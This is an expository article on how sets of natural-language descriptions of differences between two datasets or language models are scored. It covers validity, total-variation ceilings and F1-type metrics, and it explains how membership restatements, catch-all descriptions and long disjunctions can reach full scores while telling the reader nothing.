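# Descriptions that fully account for a dataset difference but tell the reader nothing

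## How a set of descriptions is scored against a dataset difference

People in machine learning and the social sciences often compare two collections of text or images. A developer may want to know how a new language model's answers differ from its predecessor's, or a sociologist may want to know how this year's letters to a newspaper differ from last year's. Reading enough of both collections to find out is slow, so since 2022 researchers have used language models to do much of the reading. One model suggests short statements in ordinary language, such as "contains a table", and another checks how often each statement is true in the two collections. The result is a list of descriptions with a figure beside each.

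A list of descriptions can also be scored on completeness, the share of the detectable difference between the two datasets that the whole list accounts for. This score is easy to misread because a list can reach 100% without informing the reader. It can do so by restating which dataset an item came from, by being vague enough to fit anything, or by listing narrow cases.

### Proposer and verifier

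The method goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used GPT-3 as the proposer, giving it five texts from each of two groups and having it complete a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". They used only five because GPT-3 could take in only a few pages at a time. Five random texts may not show a difference between groups that overlap, so the researchers also trained a small classifier to tell the groups apart and drew some of the samples from the texts it classified most confidently.

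After the proposer had suggested sixty descriptions, a second model, the verifier, tested each one on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group. For each pair, it judged whether the description fitted the first text better than the second. The five descriptions with the best record became the output. The proposer bases its guesses on a handful of texts, while the verifier can check them on as many as the available compute allows. On 54 classification tasks for which people had already written descriptions, a mid-sized GPT-3 on its own came close to the human wording 7% of the time. Extra training and the verifier raised that to 61%, and using a larger GPT-3 raised it to 76%. Pairing a proposer with a verifier is still common, though these models are long obsolete.

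Without constraints, GPT-3 in that early system tended to write suggestions like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". The second half is a claim about a group, which nobody can check on a single text. Zhong and colleagues therefore blocked words such as "group" and cut each suggestion off at the first comma or full stop. The term "description" still means a short statement that is true or false of one item.

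Newer systems change the proposer more than the verifier. For driving images, *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) samples 20 images from each set, asks for ten hypotheses per round and scores them against the full datasets. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder instead of asking a model to spot differences in the raw text. This network breaks a language model's internal activity into tens of thousands of labelled concepts. They subtracted each concept's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other, and a language model condensed the largest gaps into at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checked every hypothesis on every response. They found that Grok-4 invites further interaction 46 percentage points more often than other leading models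 and clarifies ambiguities 20 points more often. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares a proposer of this kind with one that clusters differences noted by a language model, using the same 1,000 real user prompts.

A proposer could also be a person. The score depends only on the verifier's answers, so the verifier's mistakes affect it too, and a model does not always answer yes or no as a person would.

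### Coverage, precision and validity

Suppose models A and B have each answered the same 1,000 prompts, and the proposer has come up with two descriptions, "contains a table" and "declines the request". The verifier goes through all 2,000 responses. No response that contains a table also declines the request. (The numbers are invented.)

| Description | True of A | True of B | Coverage | Precision | Validity |
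|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "contains a table" | 300 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| "declines the request" | 150 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| either one | 450 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Coverage, which the literature also calls recall, is the share of A's responses of which the description, or at least one description in the set, is true. Precision is the share of the matching responses that come from A: 450 of 500 for the pair. Validity is how much more often the description is true in A than in B,

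$$V(h) = P_A(h) - P_B(h),$$

where $P_A(h)$ is the proportion of A's items of which description $h$ is true. The name and the formula come from Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. Their version is slightly more general: three crowdworkers state how certain they are that the description holds, and validity is the difference between the average certainties. With plain yes-or-no answers it reduces to a difference of two proportions.

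When the datasets are the same size, any two of the three quantities determine the third. If coverage is $c$ and precision is $p$, then $V = c(2p-1)/p$, which gives 0.45 × 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.40 for the pair. Validity is zero when precision is one half, whatever the coverage, and equals coverage when precision is perfect. This formula doesn't hold when the datasets differ in size. If B had answered 10,000 prompts and matched at the same rate of 5%, there would be 500 matches from B instead of 50, and precision would fall from 0.90 to 0.47 even though neither model behaved differently. Validity would stay at 0.40, which is a good reason to base the completeness score on it.

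The validities of the two descriptions add up, 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40, only because the descriptions never overlap. In general

$$V(h_1 \text{ or } h_2) = V(h_1) + V(h_2) - V(h_1 \text{ and } h_2),$$

and real lists overlap a good deal. "Contains a table" and "uses structured formatting" would match many of the same responses, and adding their validities would count those responses twice. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) handles such redundancy by grouping hypotheses whose scores rise and fall together across items and keeping a few representatives. For a completeness score it is enough to evaluate the set jointly, as in the last row of the table.

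Joining descriptions with "or" suits only those that are more common in A. A description that is more common in B has negative validity and would lower the set's score unless someone first negated it. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, avoid this problem by treating each verifier answer as a 0 or 1 and fitting a logistic regression, which gives each description a positive or negative weight. They score the set by how probable it makes the observed labels. This is more flexible, but the set no longer forms a sentence that someone could read and check.

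### The ceiling

Whether a validity of 0.40 is high depends on how well any description could have done. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) makes this point for economics: an accuracy of 55% is very good for predicting stock movements but very poor for predicting the motion of the Earth. Two language models with similar training will answer many prompts in ways that nothing in the text could tell apart, and a description should not lose marks for failing to separate those answers.

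The most that any description could achieve is the total variation distance between the two sources, the largest validity that any true-or-false property of the items can reach. Write $p_A(x)$ for the probability that model A produces text $x$, and let $S$ be the set of all texts that have some property. Then

$$V(S) = \sum_{x \in S} \big[p_A(x) - p_B(x)\big] \;\le \sum_{x:\, p_A(x) > p_B(x)} \big[p_A(x) - p_B(x)\big] = \mathrm{TV}(A,B).$$

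The inequality holds because removing from $S$ every text that B produces more often, and adding every missing text that A produces more often, never lowers the sum. The right-hand side is the validity of the property "A is more likely than B to produce this", so it is the maximum. A verifier that outputs a degree of certainty between 0 and 1 cannot exceed this maximum, because intermediate values can only shrink the positive terms or add fractions of the negative ones.

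The proof that total variation distance limits validity assumes that the verifier's answer depends only on the text. A verifier who knows where each response came from can give "was written by model A" a validity of 1, even when the total variation distance is less than 1.

*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) describes the total variation distance as the fraction of one source's probability that must change to make that source identical to the other. If that fraction is 0.50 for models A and B, the pair of descriptions accounts for 0.40/0.50, or 80%, of the difference.

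A guessing game gives the same 80%. Someone draws one of the 2,000 responses at random, and a player guesses whether it came from A or B. A player who answers "A" whenever either description is true of the response, and "B" otherwise, correctly identifies 450 of A's responses and 950 of B's, which is 70% of the total. Tossing a coin gives 50%. The best possible player would reach 75%, because the lowest achievable error rate is (1 − total variation distance)/2. Using the descriptions therefore gains 20 of the 25 percentage points available above chance, or 80%.

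In this form, the score is a measure that Fudenberg and colleagues had already published, called completeness. Completeness is the reduction in prediction error that a theory achieves over a naive rule, divided by the largest reduction achievable from the same information. A leading theory of how people value gambles is 95% complete, and the best model they used of how people misjudge randomness is 24% complete. When the task is to guess which dataset an item came from, the two datasets are the same size, and every wrong guess counts the same, completeness is exactly $V/\mathrm{TV}$.

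### Estimating the ceiling

The total variation distance between two language models has to be estimated. Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table for economic data, recording the best prediction for each distinct combination of inputs. This works when every combination appears many times, but long texts almost never repeat, so a table of 2,000 different responses would record the source of each one and put the ceiling at 1.

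The usual substitute is a classifier trained to tell A's responses from B's, with its error rate $R$ measured on responses held out from training. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* why this gives a bound. No classifier can have an error rate below the lowest achievable one, so $1 - 2R$ never exceeds the true distance, and it falls short by exactly twice the classifier's excess error. If the lowest achievable error rate for A and B is 25% and the trained classifier has an error rate of 27%, the estimated ceiling is 0.46 instead of 0.50.

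If the ceiling is estimated too low, the descriptions appear to account for more of the difference than they do. With an estimate of 0.46, the pair appears to account for 87% of the difference. With a classifier that errs 30% of the time, the estimate drops to 0.40 and the pair appears to account for all of it, though a fifth of the real difference has no description. A classifier that errs 35% of the time gives 133%. This figure is the least harmful because it is plainly impossible, and capping it at 100% would hide the only sign that something was wrong.

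The same set of features can get different completeness scores depending on the strength of the predictor that sets the ceiling. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related task, predicting which of two chatbot responses a human judge had preferred. Its features had plain-language labels, and on average four were active per comparison. They captured 84% of the achievable improvement over chance when the ceiling was a predictor built on numerical representations of the text, but 67% when it was a stronger predictor, a language model trained specifically to predict preferences.

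Correcting for sampling error can inflate the completeness score. Michel and Näf subtract a safety margin from the classifier's result, so that the estimate exceeds the true distance only with a small chosen probability. For a classifier that correctly labels about 75% of 1,000 new responses from each model, the margin at the 95% level is about 0.03, which lowers the ceiling to 0.47. This is prudent when testing whether the models differ by at least that much. But completeness is validity divided by the ceiling, so the lower ceiling raises the pair's score from 80% to 85%. One can safely report only a range. True completeness is at least the validity itself, 40% here, because total variation distance never exceeds 1, and at most the validity divided by the estimated ceiling (leaving aside the sampling error in the validity).

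Rare differences are the hardest for a classifier to detect. Michel and Näf simulated two sources that were identical except that 1% of one source's items came from elsewhere. A standard classifier, which assigned each item to the more likely source, did no better than chance on 10,000 items from each. When they counted an item as foreign only if the classifier put the probability above 0.7, it flagged 75 items from the altered source and 13 from the other, a difference very unlikely to be luck. Under the usual cutoff, the estimated ceiling would have been zero and the completeness of any description meaningless. Yet someone checking a new model for an occasional bad habit may be looking for exactly that 1%. Michel and Näf also note that reducing items to a simpler representation can shrink the distance between two sources but never enlarge it, so the ceiling omits any difference that the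 representation leaves out.

### A second measure: the witness function

To reach the total variation ceiling, a set of descriptions need only pick out the texts that A is likelier than B to produce. It need not separate those where A is slightly likelier from those where A is very much likelier. An alternative measure asks for that as well, and starts from a graded quantity. Choose a kernel $k(x, y)$, a number expressing how similar two items are, and define

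$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, A) - \mathbb{E}\,k(x, B),$$

the average similarity of $x$ to A's items minus its average similarity to B's. It is large and positive where A's items are denser and negative where B's are. Statisticians call $f$ the witness function, because, as *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) explains, it indicates where the two distributions differ. Its average over A minus its average over B is the basis of a standard test for whether two samples share a source, the maximum mean discrepancy, which Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, describe in these terms.

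Completeness can then be the share of the variance of $f$, over all items from both datasets, that the descriptions predict. In the running example, suppose the 0.10 of the ceiling that the two descriptions left unexplained comes entirely from an undescribed habit of ending with a question back to the user. This happens in 150 of A's responses and 50 of B's, none of them tables or refusals. Let the kernel be 1 for two responses of the same type and 0 otherwise. Then $f$ is 0.28 for tables, 0.12 for refusals, 0.10 for closing questions and −0.50 for all the rest. Someone who knows only the two descriptions can't separate the 200 closing questions from the 1,300 remaining responses, so they must predict the group's average of −0.42 for all of them, which is far from the closing questions' actual value of 0.10. The descriptions predict 72% of the variance, against 80% on the first measure.

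If the kernel instead treats responses with closing questions as the same type as the rest, the pair predicts $f$ perfectly and scores 100%, because the descriptions no longer omit any difference that the kernel measures. The choice of kernel thus determines which differences count toward the score, as the choice of classifier did before.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, faced the same choice when they tested whether companies that sell access to a language model were serving the version they advertised. A kernel that compares only whether answers pass an automatic grader detects only differences in accuracy. With a kernel that counts only exact matches, the witness function $f$ is the excess probability of each text under one source, as *Sample What You Say* (2026) also notes, so unlimited data would reveal any difference. But with 1,000 distinct responses from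 each model, every response matches only itself, $f$ is +0.001 for all of A's responses and −0.001 for all of B's, and predicting $f$ means predicting the source label. Gao and colleagues chose a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same word piece. With about ten samples per prompt, it typically caught altered models 77% of the time, but it was much weaker at detecting models running at slightly reduced numerical precision.

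The two measures are more closely related than they appear. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) points out that testing for a difference by classification accuracy is equivalent to using a witness function that takes only two values, the classifier's predictions. Validity is the discrepancy we get when a description serves as that witness function.

### Published scores

$V/\mathrm{TV}$ and the share of witness variance are illustrations built from standard parts, not established metrics for lists of verbal descriptions. The systems that propose descriptions mostly report only a validity for each one. Fudenberg and colleagues' ratio is established in economics, where *Theory as data compression* (2026) restates it alongside restrictiveness, which measures how well the same model could have fitted invented data. A theory flexible enough to fit anything would score as complete whatever the data,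 so economists want to see both numbers.

The nearest published score for differences between datasets is PercentExplained, from *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2022). In that paper, an explanation is a rule for altering the items of one dataset to resemble the other's, for example by adding or removing a word. The score is the proportion of the distance between the datasets that the alteration removes, so it is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the altered dataset matches the target. In online comments about women and about men, adding "man" and "men" and removing "woman" closed 10.8% of the gap when the rule could treat each comment differently, and 2.6% when it had to treat all comments alike. A rule that can change anything reaches 1 but may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Kulinski and Inouye limit the number of words or groups a rule may involve, and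 leave the user to decide whether the result is still intelligible.

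## Three kinds of description that score fully and inform nobody

An alteration rule that may change anything reaches a score of 1 without explaining much, and verbal descriptions can do the same. They can do this in three ways, each of which undermines a different score and results from something ordinary in how proposers and verifiers work.

### Membership restatement

A membership restatement only says, in other words, which dataset an item came from. In their 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues imagine someone comparing high-scoring student essays with low-scoring ones to find out how the writing style differs. The description "achieves higher scores" is true of every essay in the first set and of none in the second, so its validity is 1 by definition. But the reader learns only how the essays were sorted, which they already knew. Likewise, "contains news from 2008" is a fully valid but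 useless description of how news from 2008 differs from news from 2007.

Proposers write such descriptions because their prompts often contain the label. The prompt in the 2023 system included the user's goal and how the two collections were made, which was useful information. Three of the researchers rated 400 hypotheses without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They judged 79% of the hypotheses GPT-3 had written with the goal in its prompt fully relevant, against 52% of those written without it. But a prompt that identifies the first group as high-scoring essays also gives the proposer the shortest true description of how the groups differ.

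In their 2022 system, Zhong and colleagues blocked words such as "group" only to keep each suggestion to one claim about one text. The ban also happens to rule out the bluntest restatement, "is from group 1", but it allows "achieves higher scores", which contains no blocked word.

The 2023 system added a step in which GPT-3 rewrote any suggestion containing a comparative, removing the comparison and any mention of the groups, so that "contain longer sentences than those from group B" became "contain long sentences". Zhong and colleagues also told their crowdworkers to answer "confusing" to a property like "is better than group B". They counted that answer as complete uncertainty, so a description that always received it would have a validity of zero. Jiang and colleagues instruct their proposer not to mention the models' names.

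Partial restatements are harder to catch. When the 2023 system compared reviews of American Airlines with reviews of Delta, it proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Suppose 20% of each airline's reviews complain about the staff. Then "mentions staff being unfriendly and unhelpful" correctly has a validity of 0. Adding the airline's name raises the validity to 0.20, because the description, read literally, is then false of every Delta review. The longer description is worse than "achieves higher scores", because a reader would take it for a finding about the staff.

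A score above the ceiling is a formal sign of restatement. The ceiling in the running example is 0.50, so "was written by model A", with a validity of 1, would account for 200% of the difference. A ceiling that low means that either model could have produced many of the same texts. To reach a validity of 1, the verifier must answer yes when such a text comes from A and no when the same text comes from B, which requires information from outside the text.

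This sign has limits. A weak classifier can set the ceiling too low, so a validity slightly above it may not indicate a problem. A validity below it is inconclusive too, as the airline example shows. The label can also appear in the item itself. If every news article opens with its date, "contains news from 2008" is a property of the text, so the ceiling is 1 and the description reaches it legitimately but is still useless.

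Data leakage, where a model's inputs include the answer it is supposed to predict, is a close parallel in machine learning. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on certifying machine learning systems, compares this to a weather model that learns that "it rains on a rainy day". It also describes a contest to classify marine animals by their sounds, in which one team reached almost 100% accuracy from the lengths, time stamps and order of the audio files. Hiding the source from the verifier stops "was written by model A" from scoring well, but somebody still has to decide whether a date or a time stamp counts as part of the item.

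### Catch-all

A catch-all is a description so vague that it is true of nearly everything, or that a verifier can read it as true of any item. "Is a response" is true of all 2,000 responses in the running example. Its coverage is 1 but its validity is 0, and coverage is the only metric on which it scores fully. Its precision is 0.50 here, but would be 0.90 if A had supplied nine times as many responses as B.

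Anyone who describes dataset A without comparing it to another dataset is in effect relying on coverage alone. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* warns that such descriptions are either trivial, such as "there are cars", or unmanageably exhaustive. Subtracting a description's rate in a reference dataset B from its rate in A removes the trivial ones, because they apply equally often to both.

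"Is better" is more troublesome because a response can be better in many ways, such as being more organised, more cautious, warmer or shorter. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* uses the similar "produces better responses" as its example of an overly abstract hypothesis. Suppose a verifier knows which model wrote each response and is inclined to accept the description. It can call a table from A better because it is organised, and a refusal from A better because it is cautious. It can then mark down a long answer from B for rambling and a short one for lacking detail. As long as every response is good in some respect and poor in another, the verifier can give a defensible yes for all of A's responses and a defensible no for all of B's, so the description gets a validity of 1.

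The description names no source, so a list of forbidden words will not catch it. But it is vague, and a vague description has no validity of its own until someone fixes what it means. The verifier chooses a meaning afresh for each item, using knowledge of the source. An equally lenient verifier who did not know the source would accept almost everything, and the validity would fall to about 0.

Even plain wording can leave room for interpretation. Zhong and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether "mentions people" applies to "I woke up this morning", which mentions one person. A doubtful case like this matters little unless the verifier resolves all such cases in the same model's favour.

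Existing systems contain some protection against lenient verifiers, though mostly against a different fault. Zhong and colleagues had their 2022 verifier judge each pair of texts twice, in both orders. Write $q(x, y) = 1$ if the verifier agrees that $x$ fits the description better than $y$, and 0 if not. The score for a text $a$ from A and a text $b$ from B is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[q(a, b) - q(b, a) + 1\big].$$

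A verifier that always agrees scores ½, no better than chance, so the score doesn't reward agreement alone. But a verifier that always favours A scores 1, because it agrees in one order and disagrees in the other.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), a system for comparing the style of two language models, uses two judge models and shows each judge the responses in both orders. If a judge's verdict changes with the order, the system records no difference for that judge. It then drops any description for which the judges' Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) is below 0.2. This removes words that the two judges apply differently, but it can't remove words that both apply in the same loose way.

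Proposers drift toward vagueness partly because the task asks for a comparison. In *LangLasso* (2026), a language model explains what distinguishes clusters in tables of numbers, and under one prompting strategy it often described a feature as "being higher" without saying by how much. "Higher" is neither true nor false of a single item, so someone has to turn it into a yes-or-no property, which can lose information. Suppose model A is noticeably more polite than model B, but both are polite at least 95% of the time. "Is more polite than group B" describes a real difference, but if a rewriting step reduces it to "is polite", it becomes a catch-all with a validity of at most 0.05.

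Moderate vagueness lowers a description's score surprisingly little. In one experiment, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* gave a model a persona through an added instruction and had a proposer work out what had changed, repeating this for 36 personas. A verifier judged new responses without knowing their source, and the paper measured success by AUC, the chance of ranking a random pair of responses correctly. Hypotheses that identified the persona averaged 0.96. Those that missed it, typically because they described a related but less specific trait, still averaged 0.90. A reader who saw only the second figure would have little reason to suspect that the proposer had missed the persona. A score that balances precision and coverage penalises extreme catch-alls, but it would barely penalise hypotheses like these.

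### Long disjunction

A long disjunction is a description made of many narrow cases joined by "or". The most extreme version lists all 1,000 of A's responses, as in "is this text, or this one, or this one". If no text appears in both samples, this description is true of every response from A and none from B, and its coverage, precision and validity are all 1.

The models don't need to differ for the list to work. It would separate two samples of 1,000 responses from a single model just as well, provided the model's wording varies at random. Only texts that occur in both samples would lower its validity. If 100 short answers appeared once in each sample, the best possible list would have a validity of 0.90.

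The list also gets perfect completeness scores. It accounts for 100% of a ceiling taken from a lookup table of the same responses, and it predicts all the variance of an exact-match witness function. Every score computed on the discovery sample reaches its maximum, whatever the true difference is.

If the ceiling is estimated on held-out responses and comes out at 0.50, the list accounts for 200% of the difference, the same as "was written by model A", even though the verifier has seen only the text. This is possible because the ceiling limits how much more often one source produces a property in the long run, not in a single sample, and the proposer already used the labels to choose which texts to list. Testing both descriptions on new responses distinguishes them, because a verifier who knows the source will still give "was written by model A" a validity of 1, while the list will match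 almost nothing and its validity will drop to about 0.

A list of 40 topics is easier to mistake for a summary than the full list of responses, which would run to 300,000 words at 300 words per response. Suppose a proposer considers 1,000 narrow topics, such as sailing or inheritance tax, and both models mention each topic equally often, in 4 responses out of 1,000 on average. By chance, some topics will appear more often in A's sample. The 40 with the largest surplus will average about 8 matches in A and 2 in B. If the proposer joins these 40 with "or", the description is true of 320 responses from A and 80 from B, ignoring overlaps. That gives a coverage of 0.32, a precision of 0.80 and a validity of 0.24, or 48% of the ceiling, even though the models do not differ on these topics. In new responses, each topic would average about 4 matches per model, and the validity would fall to about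 0.

Such a list could also be accurate: Model A might really mention those 40 topics more often, and the list's validity would then hold up on new data. The reader would still have 40 separate facts and no idea what connects them, which is why some researchers want to penalize long descriptions as well as test them on new items.

Proposers can come to write lists because they see only a few items at a time and can fixate on one of them. Zhong and colleagues noticed that their trained proposer sometimes "rants" about a specific text. Proposers also enumerate. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) presents a system for comparing collections of images, and its prompt tells GPT-4 not to list several concepts or give examples in parentheses. The prompt includes sample corrections, such as changing "Insects (cockroach, dragonfly, grasshopper)" to "insects". Such specific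 instructions suggest that the researchers had often seen GPT-4 write lists. But one correction turns "various nature environments like lakes, forests, and mountains" into "nature", which would fit most outdoor photographs. Discouraging lists can therefore push a proposer toward catch-alls. Perhaps for this reason, Jiang and colleagues' prompts ask for a unified property instead of a list, and also for enough detail to prevent misclassification.

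The way systems build up a set of descriptions also encourages lists. Adding a description that matches a few of A's items and none of B's can never lower the set's coverage or validity. Dunlap and colleagues have a model suggest new descriptions for the responses that the current ones misclassify, over several rounds. This is a sensible way to find what is missing, but without a limit it would produce a list of special cases. They therefore discard any description that favours one model over the other by less than 0.05. Jiang and colleagues ignore any concept whose frequency differs by less than 0.03 between datasets. A topic with a surplus of 6 responses in 1,000 fails both tests, but a single description listing all 40 topics would pass both, with a difference of 0.24.

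Rechecking hypotheses on the discovery sample won't catch the list, because the list performs perfectly on that sample. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports how many hypotheses a judge accepts on the data used to generate them, but only as a consistency check on the proposer.

### How the three kinds score

The table uses the running example, with a ceiling of 0.50. The middle column assumes a verifier who judges the discovery sample without knowing the source of each response.

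| Description | Coverage | Validity on the discovery sample | Validity if the verifier knows the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership restatement: "was written by model A" | 1 if the verifier knows the source | about 0.50 at most | 1 |
| Catch-all: "is a response" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch-all: "is better" | up to 1 | about 0.50 at most | up to 1 |
| Long disjunction: all of A's responses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
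| Long disjunction: 40 topics more common in A by chance | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

All of these descriptions pick out items from A, but none gives the reader a property for recognising new ones. In the guessing game, a player who relies on "contains a table" and "declines the request" correctly identifies the source of 70% of responses. A player given "is a response" always answers "A", and one given the list of A's old responses almost always answers "B", so both are right half the time on new responses. A player given the 40 chance topics is also right about 50% of the time. A player given "was written by model A" or "is better" can't work out an answer from the description and has to rely on whatever they could already tell about the two models.

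## The view that a better score is enough: penalising the too broad and the too narrow

"Is a response" gives a player no information, yet its coverage is 1. That figure is correct, but coverage reflects only one kind of mistake. It falls when a description misses items from A but not when the description takes in items from B, so reporting coverage alone favours descriptions that are too broad. Reporting precision alone favours descriptions that are too narrow, because precision doesn't depend on how many of A's items a description misses. "Contains the word 'rhododendron'" could reach a precision of 1 by matching only two responses, both from A.

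If the only problem is that the score fails to penalise descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, a better score should fix it. Uninformative descriptions should lose under a score that falls whenever a correct description is made broader or narrower. Researchers would then not need to limit the length of descriptions, collect new data or pay human readers.

### Two tests for a score

Much of the evidence for this view comes from a related problem, describing what a single neuron in a neural network responds to. Researchers often check such a description by showing people the inputs that activate the neuron most and asking whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this procedure measures only coverage. The inputs that activate the neuron correspond to dataset A and all other inputs to dataset B, and people are shown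 no inputs from B.

Their example is a neuron that responds only to pets. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three.

| Description | Coverage | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

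IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of items that both match the description and come from A, divided by the number that do at least one of these. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. The two always rank descriptions in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). "Pet" and "animal" have the same coverage, and "pet" and "cat" have the same precision, but only "pet" has an IoU and F1 of 1.

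Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that require no knowledge of what the words mean. Let $t_i$ be 1 if a description is true of input $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $|t|$ be the number of inputs, out of $n$, of which it is true. The missing-labels test makes the description too narrow by deleting about half of its matches at random:

$$t_i^- = \begin{cases} t_i & \text{with probability } 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 0.5 \end{cases}$$

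The extra-labels test makes it too broad by adding random inputs until it matches about twice as many:

$$t_i^+ = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_i = 1 \\ 1 & \text{with probability } \dfrac{|t|}{n-|t|} \text{ if } t_i = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For each neuron they computed the expected change in the score $s$,

$$\Delta s = \mathbb{E}\big[s(t^{\pm}) - s(t)\big],$$

and recorded whether the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

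The researchers tried 18 scores in eight settings. Four settings used image classifiers trained on objects or scenes, two used detectors of bird features such as wing colour, and two used the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. They also simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. For some of the scores, the table gives the percentage of real neurons whose score fell, averaged over the eight settings.

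| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (recall) | 98.66% | 0.00% | fails |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.65% | 53.67% | fails |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% | passes |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45% | 99.26% | passes |
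| AUPRC | 95.61% | 99.46% | passes |

Coverage never fell when the description became too broad, since extra matches can only raise it. Precision fell in a little under half the cases when the description became too narrow. Deleting matches at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so it falls about as often as it rises.

Only five of the 18 scores passed: F1, IoU, the Pearson correlation between the description's answers and the neuron's activity, the cosine similarity between the same two lists of numbers, and AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against coverage. F1 passed on average, but in the missing-labels test it fell for only 56.77% of neurons in the final layer of one scene classifier.

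Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on one input in 10,000 and the description matches it perfectly. If the description then also matches another input in every 10,000, half of its matches are wrong, but accuracy falls by only 0.0001 because the description is still right about all the other inputs. Doubling the number of matches in this way lowers F1 by a third, however rare the concept is. In the simulations, accuracy and several of the other failing scores do well when at least 10% of inputs contain the concept.

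How well a score works depends on how the inputs are sampled as well as on its formula. A common way to reduce labelling is to take half of the inputs from the neuron's strongest activations and draw the other half at random. With this sampling, correlation fell in only 60.26% of cases on the extra-labels test. Oversampling the items that fit makes any score behave more like coverage.

Errors made by adding random inputs to a correct description may be unrealistic, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier with real broader and narrower categories from a dictionary of word meanings. The same five scores passed. In a further experiment, they measured how reliably each score ranked a neuron's known concept above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88. F1 and IoU reached 0.81, hardly better than precision alone at 0.80.

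### The passing scores on two overlapping datasets

These results support the view for neurons. But B could have written most of what A writes, and few of those neurons have a similar overlap between their active and inactive cases. The table applies the five passing scores to the running example, treating a response from A as an active neuron and one from B as an inactive neuron.

| Description | F1 | IoU | Cosine | AUPRC | Correlation |
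|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "contains a table" or "declines the request" | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| the pair, or "ends with a question" | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| "is a response" | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |

F1 and IoU, which passed both tests, rank the empty description above the honest pair, as does cosine similarity. AUPRC and correlation rank the pair higher. (The correlation of a description that never varies is undefined, but it is usually counted as zero.) An honest description that also includes the closing questions, and so accounts for the whole difference, beats "is a response" on all five scores, though by only 0.01 on cosine similarity.

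The published tests didn't reveal this because they start from a correct concept, and in the simulations from a perfect one. Any change to a perfect description makes it worse. Here no honest description is perfect, because the total variation distance is only 0.50, and widening an imperfect description can improve its score. Oikarinen and colleagues show in an appendix that adding responses at random raises F1 if the share that comes from A exceeds half the current F1. The pair's F1 is 0.60, so the threshold is 30%. Of the 1,500 responses that the pair doesn't match, 550, or 37%, come from A, so even a random selection exceeds the threshold.

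The extra-labels test confirms this for the pair. Doubling its matches means adding a random third of the remaining responses, about 183 from A and 317 from B. This noise raises F1 from 0.60 to 0.63 and IoU from 0.43 to 0.46, while correlation falls from 0.46 to 0.27, as it should. F1 and IoU seldom rise this way for neurons, because most neurons are active so rarely that a random extra input almost never activates them. In the object dataset, each class accounts for 0.1% of the images.

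When two datasets are the same size, a description has a higher F1 than "is a response" only if its coverage and validity add up to more than 1. The pair's add up to 0.85. This is a high threshold for the differences that researchers actually find. Jiang and colleagues found a validity of 0.20 for "clarifies ambiguities", so it would have to be true of more than 80% of Grok-4's responses to outscore "is a response".

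This happens because F1 and IoU give no credit for items from B that a description correctly leaves out. Flach and Kull note in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that precision and recall are meant for applications in which such items add no value. A search engine, for example, gets no credit for the millions of irrelevant pages it doesn't return. But telling A from B requires leaving out B's responses as well as including A's. The pair correctly leaves out 950 of B's responses and "is a response" leaves out none, but neither number enters the formula for F1.

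### Subtracting the base rate

Correlation handles the empty description properly because it compares a description with what chance would produce. It is the same as cosine similarity except that it subtracts each list's average before comparing the two lists of numbers. A description that is true of everything therefore becomes a list of zeros, which can't correlate with anything.

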